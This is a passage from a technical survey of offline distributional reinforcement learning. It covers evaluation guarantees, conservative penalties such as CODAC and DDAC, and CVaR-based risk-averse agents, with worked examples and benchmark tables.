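4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first step.

If the model is a bell curve with a fixed width, this reduces to fitted Q-evaluation, the standard method for estimating a policy's mean return. For discounted tasks without a fixed length, the method repeatedly applies the same update to a single model.

The guarantee for H-step episodes is

total variation distance ≤ √C × (ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζ_H)

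where ζ_h is the error of the fit at step h, measured on the dataset. The coverage constant C is the largest factor by which a candidate model's average squared error can grow between the dataset and the target policy's path. Suppose there are 20 steps and each fit has an error of 0.01. With C = 4, the bound is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With C = 25 it is 1, which is the largest possible total variation distance, so the guarantee is empty even though every fit was good.

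Wu and colleagues show that the fits themselves become accurate with more data, assuming distributional Bellman completeness for the target policy. The P-DISCO bounds also assume completeness, but not only for the target policy. Wu and colleagues note that even methods that learn only the mean can diverge without an assumption of this kind.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the horizon H like H^1.5, so keeping the same guarantee for episodes twice as long takes eight times as much data. Part of this growth arises because the proof uses a separate portion of the data for each step. For discounted returns, the bound on the Wasserstein distance grows like 1/(1 − γ)^2.5. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 316, while the possible range of returns grows only tenfold. Keeping the same accuracy relative to that range would take about 1,000 times as much data.

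*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to many other loss functions. Among other things, a suitable loss must lead to the correct mixture of targets when training uses one sampled target at a time. The Wasserstein distance does not meet this condition, even though the distributional Bellman update is a contraction under that distance.

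Minimising the average Wasserstein distance to sampled targets can give the wrong distribution. For the risky action, the targets are 20 nine times in ten and −70 one time in ten. Predicting 20 with certainty gives an average distance of 0.1 × 90 = 9, while predicting the true distribution gives 16.2. Minimising this loss therefore removes the rare −70 from the prediction, however much data there is. Losses that avoid this problem include the squared Cramér distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to maximum likelihood. Quantile regression avoids it by weighting errors above and below each quantile unequally.

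When the states and actions fit in a table, the guarantees of Hong and colleagues require every state-action pair to have some chance of appearing in the data. If the rarest pair becomes half as common, the bound for the Cramér loss requires four times as much data. For larger problems, the data must cover the target policy's states and actions. The guarantee then bounds only the average error along that policy's path, so the estimated return distribution can still be badly wrong at a state the policy rarely visits.

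Deciding how to measure coverage is difficult even when estimating only the mean return. Amortila and Krishnamurthy (2026) write in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* that the right definition remained unclear for critics that are linear in fixed features, and they propose a new one.

In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes the quantile level as an input, as IQN does. They prove that it can estimate the whole return distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need for the mean. This is consistent with the larger errors in the tails, because they measure accuracy by a Wasserstein distance, which combines the errors at all quantile levels. In the standard normal example with 100 records, the standard error averaged over all levels is about 0.16,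 less than half the standard error at the 1% quantile.

### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a "combination lock" with 20 steps. At each step, one correct action keeps the agent on a good path, and any other action moves it permanently to a bad one. The only reward comes at the end. It is about 1 on the good path and −1 on the bad one, with a little noise. The target policy picks a random action one time in seven. The data covers both paths at every step, so gaps in coverage can't explain the errors.

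The table gives the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions on the good path, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Step 19 | Step 10 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| 100 fixed returns (categorical) | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Diffusion model | 0.109 | 0.234 | 0.292 |
| 100 quantiles | 0.167 | 0.494 | 0.603 |

The errors of the quantile and diffusion models grew steadily over the repeated fits, while the categorical model's error hardly changed. So error need not grow with the horizon when the data is good. However, the comparison puts the quantile model at a disadvantage, because total variation counts a slightly misplaced return as completely wrong. The task also favours the mixture model, since the true return distribution is itself a mixture of bell curves.

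Hong and colleagues ran a larger test on seven Atari games, with between 2,000 and 10,000 recorded steps. The target policy was a trained DQN agent that acted randomly 30% of the time, and the behaviour policy was the same agent acting randomly 40% of the time. In most games, their new methods had lower and less variable Wasserstein errors than QR-DQN, IQN and the method of Wu and colleagues. The ranking of the losses didn't fully match the theory. The researchers attributed this to violated assumptions, such as completeness, and to the difficulty of training deep networks. The two policies were very similar, but further tests with worse coverage led to similar conclusions. None of these tests let the agent search for actions with high predicted returns, as it would when learning a new policy offline.

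### Recorded returns or bootstrapped returns?

If the dataset contains complete episodes, a critic could learn to predict the recorded return that followed each action instead of bootstrapping. Its targets would then contain no predictions for unseen actions, so overestimates couldn't feed back into later targets. But a recorded return depends on what the behaviour policy did next, and the learned policy may act differently.

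This matters most when several policies collected the data. Suppose an action leads to a state where an expert always earns 100 and a beginner always earns 10, and each supplied half the records. A critic fitted to the recorded returns predicts 10 or 100 with equal probability, a mean of 55. If the learned policy behaves like the expert, the true return is always 100. More data from the same mixture would not correct the prediction. A risk-averse agent that judges actions by the worst 10% of returns would be misled even more, because it would value this action at 10 and might avoid it, even though the action is safe under the learned policy.

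Reweighting the recorded returns can correct the mismatch. For each later action, the target policy's probability is divided by the behaviour policy's, and the product of these ratios is the return's weight. Wu and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the horizon, because a few episodes get most of the weight. With a mixed dataset, the behaviour policy's probabilities are also often unknown.

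Bootstrapping needs only the recorded reward and next state, so what the behaviour policy did afterwards doesn't matter. Kuang and colleagues explain that the rest of the return under the target policy is unobserved, so they draw it from the model fitted in the previous round. In the example, a critic that bootstraps with the expert's actions can learn the correct return of 100, even from a record in which the beginner acted next. But the previous model's errors carry over and can accumulate, as they do for a scalar critic.

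*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs ranges meant to contain a new return with a stated probability. To estimate a return, it adds up several recorded rewards and draws the remainder from a learned return distribution. It uses weights over the recorded steps to correct for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated.

The two Atari policies of Hong and colleagues illustrate this trade-off. In a game with four actions, the target policy picks the agent's preferred action 77.5% of the time and the behaviour policy 70%. Each later step multiplies the weight by 1.11 if the agent took its preferred action and by 0.75 if it didn't. The table assumes that γ is 0.99 and that every round of fitting adds an error of 1. The last column is the approximate amount of data needed to make up for the unequal weights.

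| Recorded rewards in each target | Limit on accumulated error | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1× |
| 10 | 10.5 | 1.3× |
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.7× |
| 500 | 1.0 | 535,000× |

Using ten recorded rewards looks worthwhile here, but the table ignores the extra noise in longer sums of rewards, and these policies differ only in how often they act at random. The weights become unequal much sooner if the learned policy differs more from the behaviour policy, and offline learning is most useful when the two differ a lot. On the mixed Walker2d data, a critic fitted to recorded returns would have blended the results of good and bad policies, but its targets would not have pushed its predictions towards 770,000.

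## How do conservative variants treat actions the data does not cover?

A distributional critic needs pessimism as much as a scalar one, but there are more ways to apply it. When the data covers an action poorly, CODAC (conservative offline distributional actor-critic; Ma et al., 2021) in theory lowers every quantile of that action's return by the same amount. Iwaki and Osogami object that the tails need more pessimism than the middle, and give each quantile its own penalty. Other methods leave the critic unchanged and keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

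### CODAC's penalty

CODAC adds a penalty to the loss that fits the critic to its Bellman targets. In the simplest version, the loss for one state, action and quantile level is

(q − t)² + α × c₀(s,a) × q

where q is the predicted quantile, t is the target quantile, α sets the strength of the penalty, and c₀(s,a) depends on how well the data covers the action. The loss is smallest at q = t − c(s,a), where c(s,a) = αc₀(s,a)/2. This shift is the same at every quantile level, so the distribution moves down without changing shape.

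The weight c₀ compares the learned policy's preferences with the dataset:

c₀(s,a) = (μ(a|s) − b(a|s)) / b(a|s)

Here b(a|s) is the share of records in state s that contain action a, and μ(a|s) is the action's probability under a policy that favours high predicted returns. If an action is five times as probable under μ as in the dataset, its c₀ is 4.

For example, suppose 90% of the records contain the safe action from earlier and 10% contain the risky one, while μ picks each half the time. With α = 2, one update has this effect on targets that are otherwise correct:

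| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | −0.44 | 4 |
| Returns before the penalty | 10 | 20 or −70 |
| Returns after the penalty | 10.44 | 16 or −74 |
| Mean after the penalty | 10.44 | 7 |

The agent now prefers the safe action, although the risky one has the higher true mean. This is because the risky action is rare in the data, not because it can lead to a loss. If the proportions in the data were reversed, CODAC would lower the safe action's estimated return to 6 and slightly raise both of the risky action's estimated returns.

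The weight also does not depend on the size of the dataset. An action has the same c₀ whether it accounts for 10 of 100 records or 10,000 of 100,000, so α has to fall as the data grows for the penalty to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

CODAC's penalty, averaged over the dataset, is the same as CQL's because the division by b(a|s) cancels. An action's Q-value is the average of its quantiles, so this version penalises only the mean. The squared loss spreads the reduction evenly across the quantiles.

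### What the theorems guarantee

Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every recorded state, every action and every quantile level:

true quantile ≥ predicted quantile + min(c − Δ) / (1 − γ)

The minimum is over all states and actions, and Δ bounds the sampling error:

Δ(s,a) = (1/ζ) × √(5|S| × log(4|S||A|/δ) / n(s,a))

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n(s,a) is the number of records of the pair, and ζ is the lowest probability density anywhere in the return distributions. If α is large enough that the shift c exceeds Δ everywhere, every predicted quantile is a lower bound on the true one. The mean and the CVaR are averages of quantiles, so their predictions are lower bounds too.

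A second inequality limits the underestimate to the largest value of (c + Δ)/(1 − γ). (The paper prints a minus sign before Δ, but without a penalty that version would imply that every prediction is too high.)

With 10 states, 2 actions, 1,000 records of each state-action pair and 95% confidence, the required shift Δ is at least 61% of the range of possible returns. Bootstrapping adds up the shifts from later steps, so with γ = 0.99 a shift of that size would accumulate to about 61 times the range. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the penalty but is little help in choosing its strength.

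Its assumptions also exclude the hardest cases, actions that never appear in a recorded state, because c₀ would then divide by zero. Every action must appear at least occasionally in every recorded state. Ma and colleagues suggest giving unrecorded actions a tiny frequency. But if μ picks such an action half the time, a frequency of 0.001 gives a c₀ of 499 and a frequency of 0.0001 gives 4,999, so the penalty depends on an arbitrary choice. The error term Δ is still infinite for these actions.

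The proof also assumes that every return distribution is smooth, with nonzero density throughout its range. This again rules out the risky action, as well as any action whose return is certain. Finally, the proof assumes a table of states and actions instead of a neural network.

Another theorem concerns the gap between covered and uncovered actions. If α is large enough, the average prediction for the dataset's actions minus the average for μ's actions is at least as large as the true difference at every quantile level. In the example above, the true means average 10.1 over the dataset's actions and 10.5 over μ's, a difference of −0.4. After one update, the predicted averages are 10.1 and 8.72, a difference of 1.38.

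This gap changes the agent's behaviour because it can change how the actions rank. A wider gap is not necessarily more accurate, and here it leads the agent to choose the worse action.

### From the theorem to the working algorithm

The working version of CODAC replaces μ with a sum over actions at each quantile level:

log Σₐ exp(q(s,a)) − average q over the dataset's actions

The actions with the highest predictions dominate the first term, so it pushes those down hardest. For continuous actions, CODAC estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten drawn from the policy. It penalises only one randomly chosen quantile level per update, because penalising all of them would be too slow. It also adjusts α automatically, raising it when the scaled penalty exceeds a threshold and lowering it otherwise. *Conservative Q-Learning* adjusts α in the same way, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement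 Learning* describes as a way to keep the critic conservative without making it too pessimistic to be useful.

With this penalty, the quantiles no longer all fall by the same amount. At the median, the predictions are 20 for the risky action and 10 for the safe one, so the penalty lowers almost only the risky action's prediction. At the 5% level, they are −70 and 10, so it lowers the safe action's prediction instead. The penalty therefore lowers the predictions for the risky action's good outcomes and the safe action's bad ones, which is odd for an agent meant to avoid bad outcomes.

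The working version also replaces the squared loss with the quantile Huber loss, whose slope stops growing once the error is large. With the plain quantile loss, a constant downward push of λ moves the prediction for level τ to the target's quantile at level τ − λ. If λ = 0.05, the risky action's predicted chance of losing 70 rises from 10% to 15%, while most of its quantiles stay at 20. For levels below 5%, the loss has no minimum, so the predictions can keep falling unless something else stops them, such as the adjustable α or the parameters that the quantiles share.

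### How much the penalty helps

Ma and colleagues trained CODAC with and without the penalty on D4RL's three medium-expert locomotion datasets. The scores are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert:

| Dataset | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert | 93.6 | 12.1 |
| Hopper-Medium-Expert | 111.9 | 25.8 |
| Walker2d-Medium-Expert | 111.3 | 5.9 |

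Learning the return distribution did not remove the need for pessimism here. The researchers also compared the penalised and unpenalised critics at 1,000 recorded state-action pairs and 32 quantile levels. In 91% to 95% of cases, the penalised critic had the wider gap between its estimates for recorded actions and for the unpenalised policy's actions, so the widening predicted by the theory also appears in neural networks.

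On the ordinary version of D4RL, where only the mean return counts, CODAC scored higher than CQL on 10 of 12 datasets. The table averages the scores over the three robots:

| Data | CQL | CODAC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| Medium | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| Mixed | 40.5 | 59.2 |
| Medium-expert | 90.7 | 96.1 |
| All | 52.4 | 60.8 |

About half of the total improvement comes from one dataset, Hopper-Mixed, where the score rose from 48.6 to 100.2. CODAC's average advantage on the other eleven is 4.5 points. Some scores also varied widely between the five runs. CODAC averaged 70.4 on HalfCheetah-Medium-Expert with a standard deviation of 19.4, but its score for the same dataset in the ablation is 93.6.

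The comparison between CODAC and CQL was uneven. Ma and colleagues copied CQL's scores from the D4RL paper, but tuned CODAC's penalty, learning rate and other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the environment, which a truly offline learner could not do. CODAC also had a different network and underlying algorithm. The 2021 results show that a conservative distributional method could compete with the best scalar methods of the time, but they don't isolate the benefit of modelling the return distribution.

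In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a quantile critic to schedule factory jobs so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Their method, CDQAC, applies CQL's penalty to the mean of the predicted distribution. To isolate the penalty's effect, they replaced it with CODAC's penalty on individual quantiles and kept everything else the same.

The score was the percentage by which a schedule exceeded the best known finishing time. On new problems like those in training, CDQAC averaged 11.19%, compared with 11.35% when using CODAC's penalty at the best of seven strengths. Across all four tests, that setting was 1.59% worse than CDQAC in relative terms, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The other moderate settings were 2% to 5.3% worse, and the strongest was 23.6% worse.

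Penalising each quantile therefore gave no benefit to an agent that acts only on the mean. One likely reason is that the action with the highest mean also had the highest 95% quantile in about 90% of the states tested. An agent that acts on the lower tail might still benefit, but these deterministic scheduling problems can't test that.

The value of pessimism depends on how widely the data covers the possible actions. In the same study, the training data came from a random scheduler that tried a wide variety of actions, and removing the penalty increased the score by only 2.5%, less than the 4.2% from replacing the quantile critic. On the much narrower medium-expert datasets, removing CODAC's penalty ruined the policy.

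### A separate penalty for each quantile

Iwaki and Osogami start from the result that a quantile's sampling error is larger where returns are sparse. A uniform shift large enough to cover the error in the tails is larger than necessary in the middle, and may make the agent reject good actions. They instead subtract an amount φ(s,a,τ) that depends on the quantile level, which they call quantile distortion.

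Ideally, φ would be at least as large as the sampling error, but calculating that requires the unknown density of the returns. Their algorithm, DDAC (distorted distributional actor-critic), therefore trains an ensemble of ten critics and uses their disagreement as a substitute. The training target for quantile j is

r + γ × (the critics' average quantile j for the next state and action) − β × (their standard deviation for quantile j at the current state and action)

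where β sets the strength of the penalty. The critics compute the averages and standard deviations from slowly updated copies of themselves, so that the penalty doesn't change too abruptly.

In the earlier ensemble example, one critic predicts the risky action's true distribution and the other predicts a certain 20. If each uses ten quantiles, they differ only in the lowest, where their predictions of −70 and 20 have a standard deviation of 45. With β = 0.5, DDAC lowers the target for that quantile by 22.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. A uniform penalty with the same effect on the mean would lower all ten by 2.25. The two penalties are equivalent for an agent that maximises the mean, but DDAC's is much larger for one that judges actions by their worst 10% of outcomes.

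If neither critic's training data includes a loss, both may predict 20, in which case DDAC applies no penalty. CODAC would still lower the action's value if the policy chose it more often than the dataset did. A penalty based on disagreement between critics can differ greatly from one based on rarity in the data, even for the same action.

Another weakness of DDAC's formula is that it does not directly penalise actions missing from the dataset, however much the critics disagree about them. It subtracts the critics' disagreement about the current action, which always comes from the dataset, but not their disagreement about the next action, which may not. The actor then maximises the critics' plain average. The value of an unrecorded action therefore falls only if the networks generalise the pessimism they learned from recorded actions.

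Bootstrapping also means that the choice of penalty for each quantile at the current step can have little effect on the final distribution. Iwaki and Osogami prove that repeated updates converge, and that the final reduction at each quantile is the current penalty φ(s,a,τ) plus a contribution from later steps. This contribution lies between γ/(1 − γ) times the smallest and largest values of φ across all states, actions and quantiles. With γ = 0.99 and penalties between 0.1 and 1, the current step contributes at most 1, while later steps contribute between 9.9 and 99.

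Iwaki and Osogami tested DDAC on one simulated inventory-management task, with CODAC as the only baseline. The dataset combined trajectories from a trained expert and a random policy. Both methods used 32 quantiles and networks of the same size. The researchers tried five penalty strengths for DDAC and six combinations of settings for CODAC. Over ten runs with the best settings, DDAC learned more stably than CODAC and finished with a higher mean return and a higher average over the worst 10% of returns. The paper presents these results only as a graph.

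This is weak evidence that the tails need a larger penalty. Averaging ten critics can stabilise training by itself, and the experiment didn't test a version of DDAC with a uniform penalty and the same ensemble. CODAC as implemented doesn't apply the uniform shift from the theory either, so the comparison doesn't directly test the original objection.

### Constraining the policy instead

A penalty based on frequency can also undervalue good actions that are in the data but rare. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, make this criticism of CQL and CODAC and constrain the policy instead. Their main method, RADAC, trains an IQN critic without any penalty. Its actor is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into actions step by step and can imitate several distinct kinds of recorded behaviour. The actor's loss combines imitation of the dataset with the critic's estimate of the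 worst 10% of returns:

imitation loss − η × average predicted CVaR

The weight η sets how far the actor may depart from imitation to improve its worst outcomes.

One way to check whether a policy stays near the data is to count its out-of-distribution actions, defined here as those unusually far from the nearest recorded action in similar states. On three medium-expert datasets, about 1% of RADAC's actions were out-of-distribution by this measure, compared with 6% to 29% of ORAAC's. ORAAC chooses an action by imitating the data and then adding a limited adjustment.

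They also ran CODAC again on versions of D4RL with random penalties for dangerous movements. The table compares the mean returns on the mixed datasets with those from 2021, in both cases for the version of CODAC that optimises the worst 10% of returns:

| Robot | CODAC, Ma and colleagues | CODAC, Fukazawa and colleagues | RADAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 396.4 | −0.1 | 525.8 |
| Hopper | 1551.2 | −47.8 | 385.6 |
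| Walker2d | 450.0 | 33.6 | 615.9 |

CODAC failed almost completely in the new runs. Fukazawa and colleagues tuned several of the other baselines but kept CODAC's published settings, and the tasks may differ in details. The discrepancy is still large enough to change the conclusion, since CODAC's original score on Hopper is four times RADAC's. *RS-Diffuser* (2026), which uses a distributional critic to guide a diffusion planner, reports the best overall results on the same family of tasks. But its CODAC scores for the medium and mixed datasets match those from 2021, so they are probably copies and don't show which set of scores is more typical.

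### What a lowered distribution still means

A conservative distribution is a lower bound on the returns, not a calibrated forecast. After the penalty in the first example, the risky action has predicted returns of 16 and −74. The predicted chance of a return above 18 is therefore zero, although the true chance is 90%. If the theorem's conditions hold, we can conclude only that the true return at each quantile level is probably no lower than predicted.

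The gap can be large in practice. On the Walker2d datasets where ORAAC overestimated its returns, Ma and colleagues found that CODAC underestimated them:

| Dataset | Measured return | CODAC's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 240.2 | 55.7 |
| Mixed | 127.1 | 97.6 |
| Medium-expert | 370 | 39.7 |

The policy with the highest measured return had the lowest predicted return, so the predictions would be useless for choosing between the three policies, even though each critic was good enough to train one. Predictions of risk have the same problem. On the medium-expert version with random penalties, CODAC predicted an average of −127.8 over the worst 10% of returns, but the measured average was 265.3.

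Lowering a distribution also doesn't restore outcomes that the data missed. If all ten records of the risky action show a return of 20, lowering every quantile by 4 changes the prediction to a guaranteed return of 16, which still doesn't include a possible loss. Bringing the lowest quantiles down to their true value of −70 would require lowering every quantile by 90, and the critic would then predict a guaranteed loss of 70.

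Bootstrapping can even make a lack of data look like randomness. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states, both of which always give a return of 20. If the critic lowers the return in one of them by 10 because data there is sparse, then without discounting it predicts 20 or 10 with equal probability for the earlier action. A risk-averse agent would value that action at 10, and it could not tell from the predicted distribution that the spread came from the penalty.

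## Does the distribution help an agent avoid rare bad outcomes?

The distribution can help, but only if the agent's objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes and the critic predicts them accurately enough. On some tasks, agents trained with such an objective avoided dangers that mean-maximising agents ran into, but on others their worst outcomes were as bad as or worse than those of an ordinary scalar method.

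### Scoring actions by their bad outcomes

If q(τ) is the return at quantile level τ, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst fraction α of outcomes is

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(τ) dτ

At α = 0.1, the safe action from earlier scores 10 and the risky one scores −70. For larger α, the risky action scores 20 − 9/α, which stays below the safe action's 10 until α reaches 0.9.

CVaR belongs to a family of criteria called distorted expectations, which are weighted averages of the quantiles:

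Φ_g = ∫₀¹ q(τ) g(τ) dτ

The weights g(τ) average 1, and equal weights give the mean. CVaR uses a weight of 1/α up to level α and 0 above it, so good outcomes don't affect it. If the risky action's gain were 2,000 instead of 20, its 10% CVaR would still be −70. A compromise called Mean-CVaR adds ω times the mean to (1 − ω) times the CVaR. The agent then takes the risky action only if ω is above about 0.99 when the gain is 20, or above about 0.04 when the gain is 2,000.

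### Imitation with a risk-averse adjustment

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ORAAC, the first fully offline algorithm for this kind of objective. It chooses and improves actions as follows:

1. An imitation model trained on the dataset proposes an action b.
2. A second network adds an adjustment, so the final action is b + λξ(s,b). A small λ keeps the action close to the recorded ones.
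3. An IQN critic estimates the action's 10% CVaR from its lowest quantiles.
4. Training changes the adjustments to raise this estimate.

D4RL's locomotion tasks are almost deterministic, so the researchers added random penalties. HalfCheetah has a 10% chance of losing 70 at each step above a speed limit. Hopper and Walker2d have the same chance of losing 50 and 30 when the body tilts too far. The table shows the 10% CVaR of whole-episode returns for ORAAC and for a version that maximises the mean with the same kind of critic and imitation model:

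| Dataset | Trained on the mean | Trained on CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Medium | 66 | 214 |
| Hopper-Medium | 1,008 | 1,416 |
| Walker2d-Medium | 31 | 751 |
| HalfCheetah-Expert | 556 | 595 |
| Hopper-Expert | 606 | 980 |
| Walker2d-Expert | 773 | 1,172 |

The two versions differ only in their objective, so these results favour using the distribution. However, training on CVaR also raised the mean return on five of the six datasets, so the version trained to maximise the mean was failing to do so. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that CVaR acts as a form of pessimism. It equals the lowest mean possible when each outcome can be made up to 1/α times as likely, so maximising it guards against some errors in the estimated probabilities. Other safeguards still matter, because without the imitation model, the CVaR on the three medium datasets fell to between −55 and 71.

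The same paper includes a test of whether the mean and variance would be enough. Agents that learned by acting drove a simulated car to a goal, with a 20% chance of losing 25 at each step above a speed limit. Staying below the limit gave a return of 48, while speeding gave a mean of 80 and a 10% CVaR of about 16. The agent that modelled the full return distribution obeyed the limit. Another agent, which assumed bell-shaped returns, kept speeding, and the paper attributes this to that assumption. But a bell curve with the correct mean and variance would put the CVaR of speeding at about 17, far below 48. The mistake therefore more likely came from the agent's estimate of the variance than from the shape of its curve.

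### A shortcut through a dangerous region

Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on two navigation tasks. In Risky PointMass, a point moves across a square to a goal in one corner and loses a little reward at each step until it arrives. Cutting through a circular region in the middle is shorter, but each step inside it has a 10% chance of a penalty of 50. The dataset holds everything a mean-maximising agent experienced during 100 training episodes.

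The researchers trained CODAC once to maximise the mean and once to maximise the 10% CVaR. The table shows results from 100 test episodes, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Mean | Median | 10% CVaR | Steps in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAC, trained on CVaR | −6.1 | −4.9 | −14.7 | 0 |
| CODAC, trained on the mean | −8.6 | −4.1 | −52.0 | 108 |
| CQL (scalar critic) | −7.5 | −4.2 | −43.4 | 93 |
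| ORAAC | −10.7 | −4.6 | −64.1 | 139 |

A distributional critic did not protect an agent that used only the mean of the predicted returns. The version of CODAC that did this performed slightly worse than CQL. ORAAC performed worst even though it was trained on CVaR, probably because it stayed close to the behaviour of an agent that often crossed the region.

In this task, however, an agent could avoid the region without lowering its average return. A single step in the region lowers the return by 5 on average, whereas the detour lowers the median return by less than 1. An agent with accurate Q-values would therefore avoid the region too. Ma and colleagues suggest that CQL's mean return was poor because rare penalties may be missing from the data, but the CVaR version of CODAC learned to avoid the region from the same data.

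Not every distorted expectation had this effect. With the Wang criterion, whose weights fall gradually towards the best outcomes, CODAC spent only 7 steps in the region and had a CVaR of −16.8. But with weights modelled on human gambling decisions, it spent 103 steps there, about as many as when it maximised the mean.

Risky Ant replaces the point with a simulated four-legged robot. Training on CVaR instead of the mean lowered CODAC's mean return from −433 to −456 but improved its CVaR from −847 to −687. It also cut the steps in the dangerous region from 936 to 348. The CVaR scores had standard deviations of 309 and 150 between runs, so the reduction in dangerous steps is the more reliable result.

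### Mixed results on the walking robots

On the locomotion tasks with random penalties, training CODAC on CVaR improved its CVaR on only five of nine datasets. In each cell below, the first number is the 10% CVaR after training on the mean, and the second is the 10% CVaR after training on CVaR:

| Robot | Medium | Mixed | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −42 → −28 | 149 → 239 | 123 → 151 |
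| Hopper | 953 → 976 | 1,458 → 1,450 | 1,024 → 986 |
| Walker2d | 1,159 → 902 | 106 → 261 | 2,035 → 1,889 |

On Walker2d-Medium, training the agent to improve its worst outcomes made them worse, and CQL scored 1,344, higher than both versions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the mean and CVaR are highly correlated on these datasets, and that noisier CVaR estimates can make training unstable. Falling over, for example, ends the episode and lowers both the mean and CVaR. The agent then gains little from optimizing CVaR instead of the mean, but it still has to rely on the lower quantiles, which are often the hardest to estimate.

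Most of these differences are also uncertain. On Walker2d-Medium, the standard deviations across runs were 357 and 492. Each run had only ten test episodes, so its "worst 10%" was a single episode.

On HalfCheetah-Mixed, the CVaR-trained agent broke the speed limit in 11% of steps, compared with 54% for the mean-trained agent. But on Walker2d-Mixed, the CVaR-trained agent tilted too far in 15% of steps, compared with 9% for the mean-trained agent. These figures come from one trained agent of each kind.

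ORAAC's results were also hard to reproduce. Its CVaR on Hopper-Medium was 1,416 in the original paper but 768 when Ma and colleagues ran it.

### Each decision or the whole episode?

ORAAC and CODAC compare actions by the CVaR of the return from the current state onwards. Choosing actions this way may not maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of whole episodes, which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) calls static CVaR.

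Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove this with a two-step problem. Suppose α is 0.2 and there is no discounting. The first step pays 1 and ends the episode with probability 0.7. Otherwise it pays nothing and leads to a choice between a certain 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. At that point the gamble's worst 20% of outcomes are all 0, so the agent takes the 0.01. Over whole episodes, this is a bad choice:

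| Choice | Returns over whole episodes | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.01 | 0.01 (30%), 1 (70%) | 0.01 |
| Gamble | 0 (9%), 1 (91%) | 0.55 |

An agent that gambles ends up with nothing only if it is unlucky twice. More data wouldn't correct the mistake, because the agent's predictions are already exact.

A different criterion, dynamic CVaR, applies CVaR at every step to the reward plus the next state's dynamic CVaR. It values an action as if every step turned out badly. Lim and Malik show that the usual method doesn't maximise this criterion either. Suppose the agent chooses at the start between a certain 0.01 and the gamble, with a second attempt if the first fails. Dynamic CVaR values the gamble as if both attempts fail, so it ranks the 0.01 higher. But the return distribution for the two attempts has a 20% CVaR of 0.55, so an agent with an accurate distributional critic gambles.

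The best decision for the whole episode can also depend on rewards already received. Suppose half of all episodes start with a bonus of 100, and in every episode the agent then chooses between the safe and risky actions. Always choosing the safe action gives a 10% CVaR of 10 and a mean of 60. Taking the risky action only after a bonus raises the mean to 60.5 and leaves the CVaR at 10, because even when the risky action turns out badly, the episode ends with 30. A policy can't do this if it depends only on a current state that doesn't record the bonus. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among such policies.

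A bonus doesn't always justify taking more risk. If the risky action's loss were 200, unlucky episodes after a bonus would end with a return of −100 and lower the CVaR, so the agent should stay cautious.

### Optimising the whole episode

The usual repair relies on another way to write CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[max(s − Z, 0)] / α }

The best s is the α-quantile of the return. For a fixed s, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which its return falls below s. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) explains that this becomes an ordinary decision problem if the state includes s and the agent replaces s after each reward r with (s − r)/γ, the amount it still needs. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current starting s and resetting the starting s to the α-quantile of the new policy's returns.

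This version is hard to learn because the agent gets its training reward only at the end of the episode, and may need to see the same step with many values of s. Lim and Malik show that a distributional critic can help, because its predicted returns are enough to calculate the expected shortfall for any s, without a separate prediction for each. In the two-step example, s is 1 when the agent reaches the choice. The expected shortfall is 0.3 for the gamble and 0.99 for the certain payment, so the agent correctly gambles.

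Their guarantee covers only problems where the best policy depends on the current state alone. For those problems, they prove that under certain conditions an update leaves the correct return distributions unchanged, but they don't prove that training will reach those distributions.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) adapted the idea to fixed datasets. Its critic and actor receive the rewards so far and the current discount as extra inputs. The critic's predictions for the start of the episode set the threshold, and the actor learns to raise the total return only where it falls below that threshold. Other risk criteria, such as Mean-CVaR, use several thresholds. One version builds on TD3+BC, a standard actor-critic method with a scalar critic and an imitation term.

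They tested it on the medium datasets for the robots with random penalties, using Mean-CVaR with most of the weight on the worst 20%. These are the 20% CVaR scores, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Robot | TD3+BC | Whole-episode version of TD3+BC | CODAC | ORAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.2 | 38.6 | 14.2 | 19.2 |
| Hopper | 56.6 | 43.4 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Walker2d | 69.8 | 81.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

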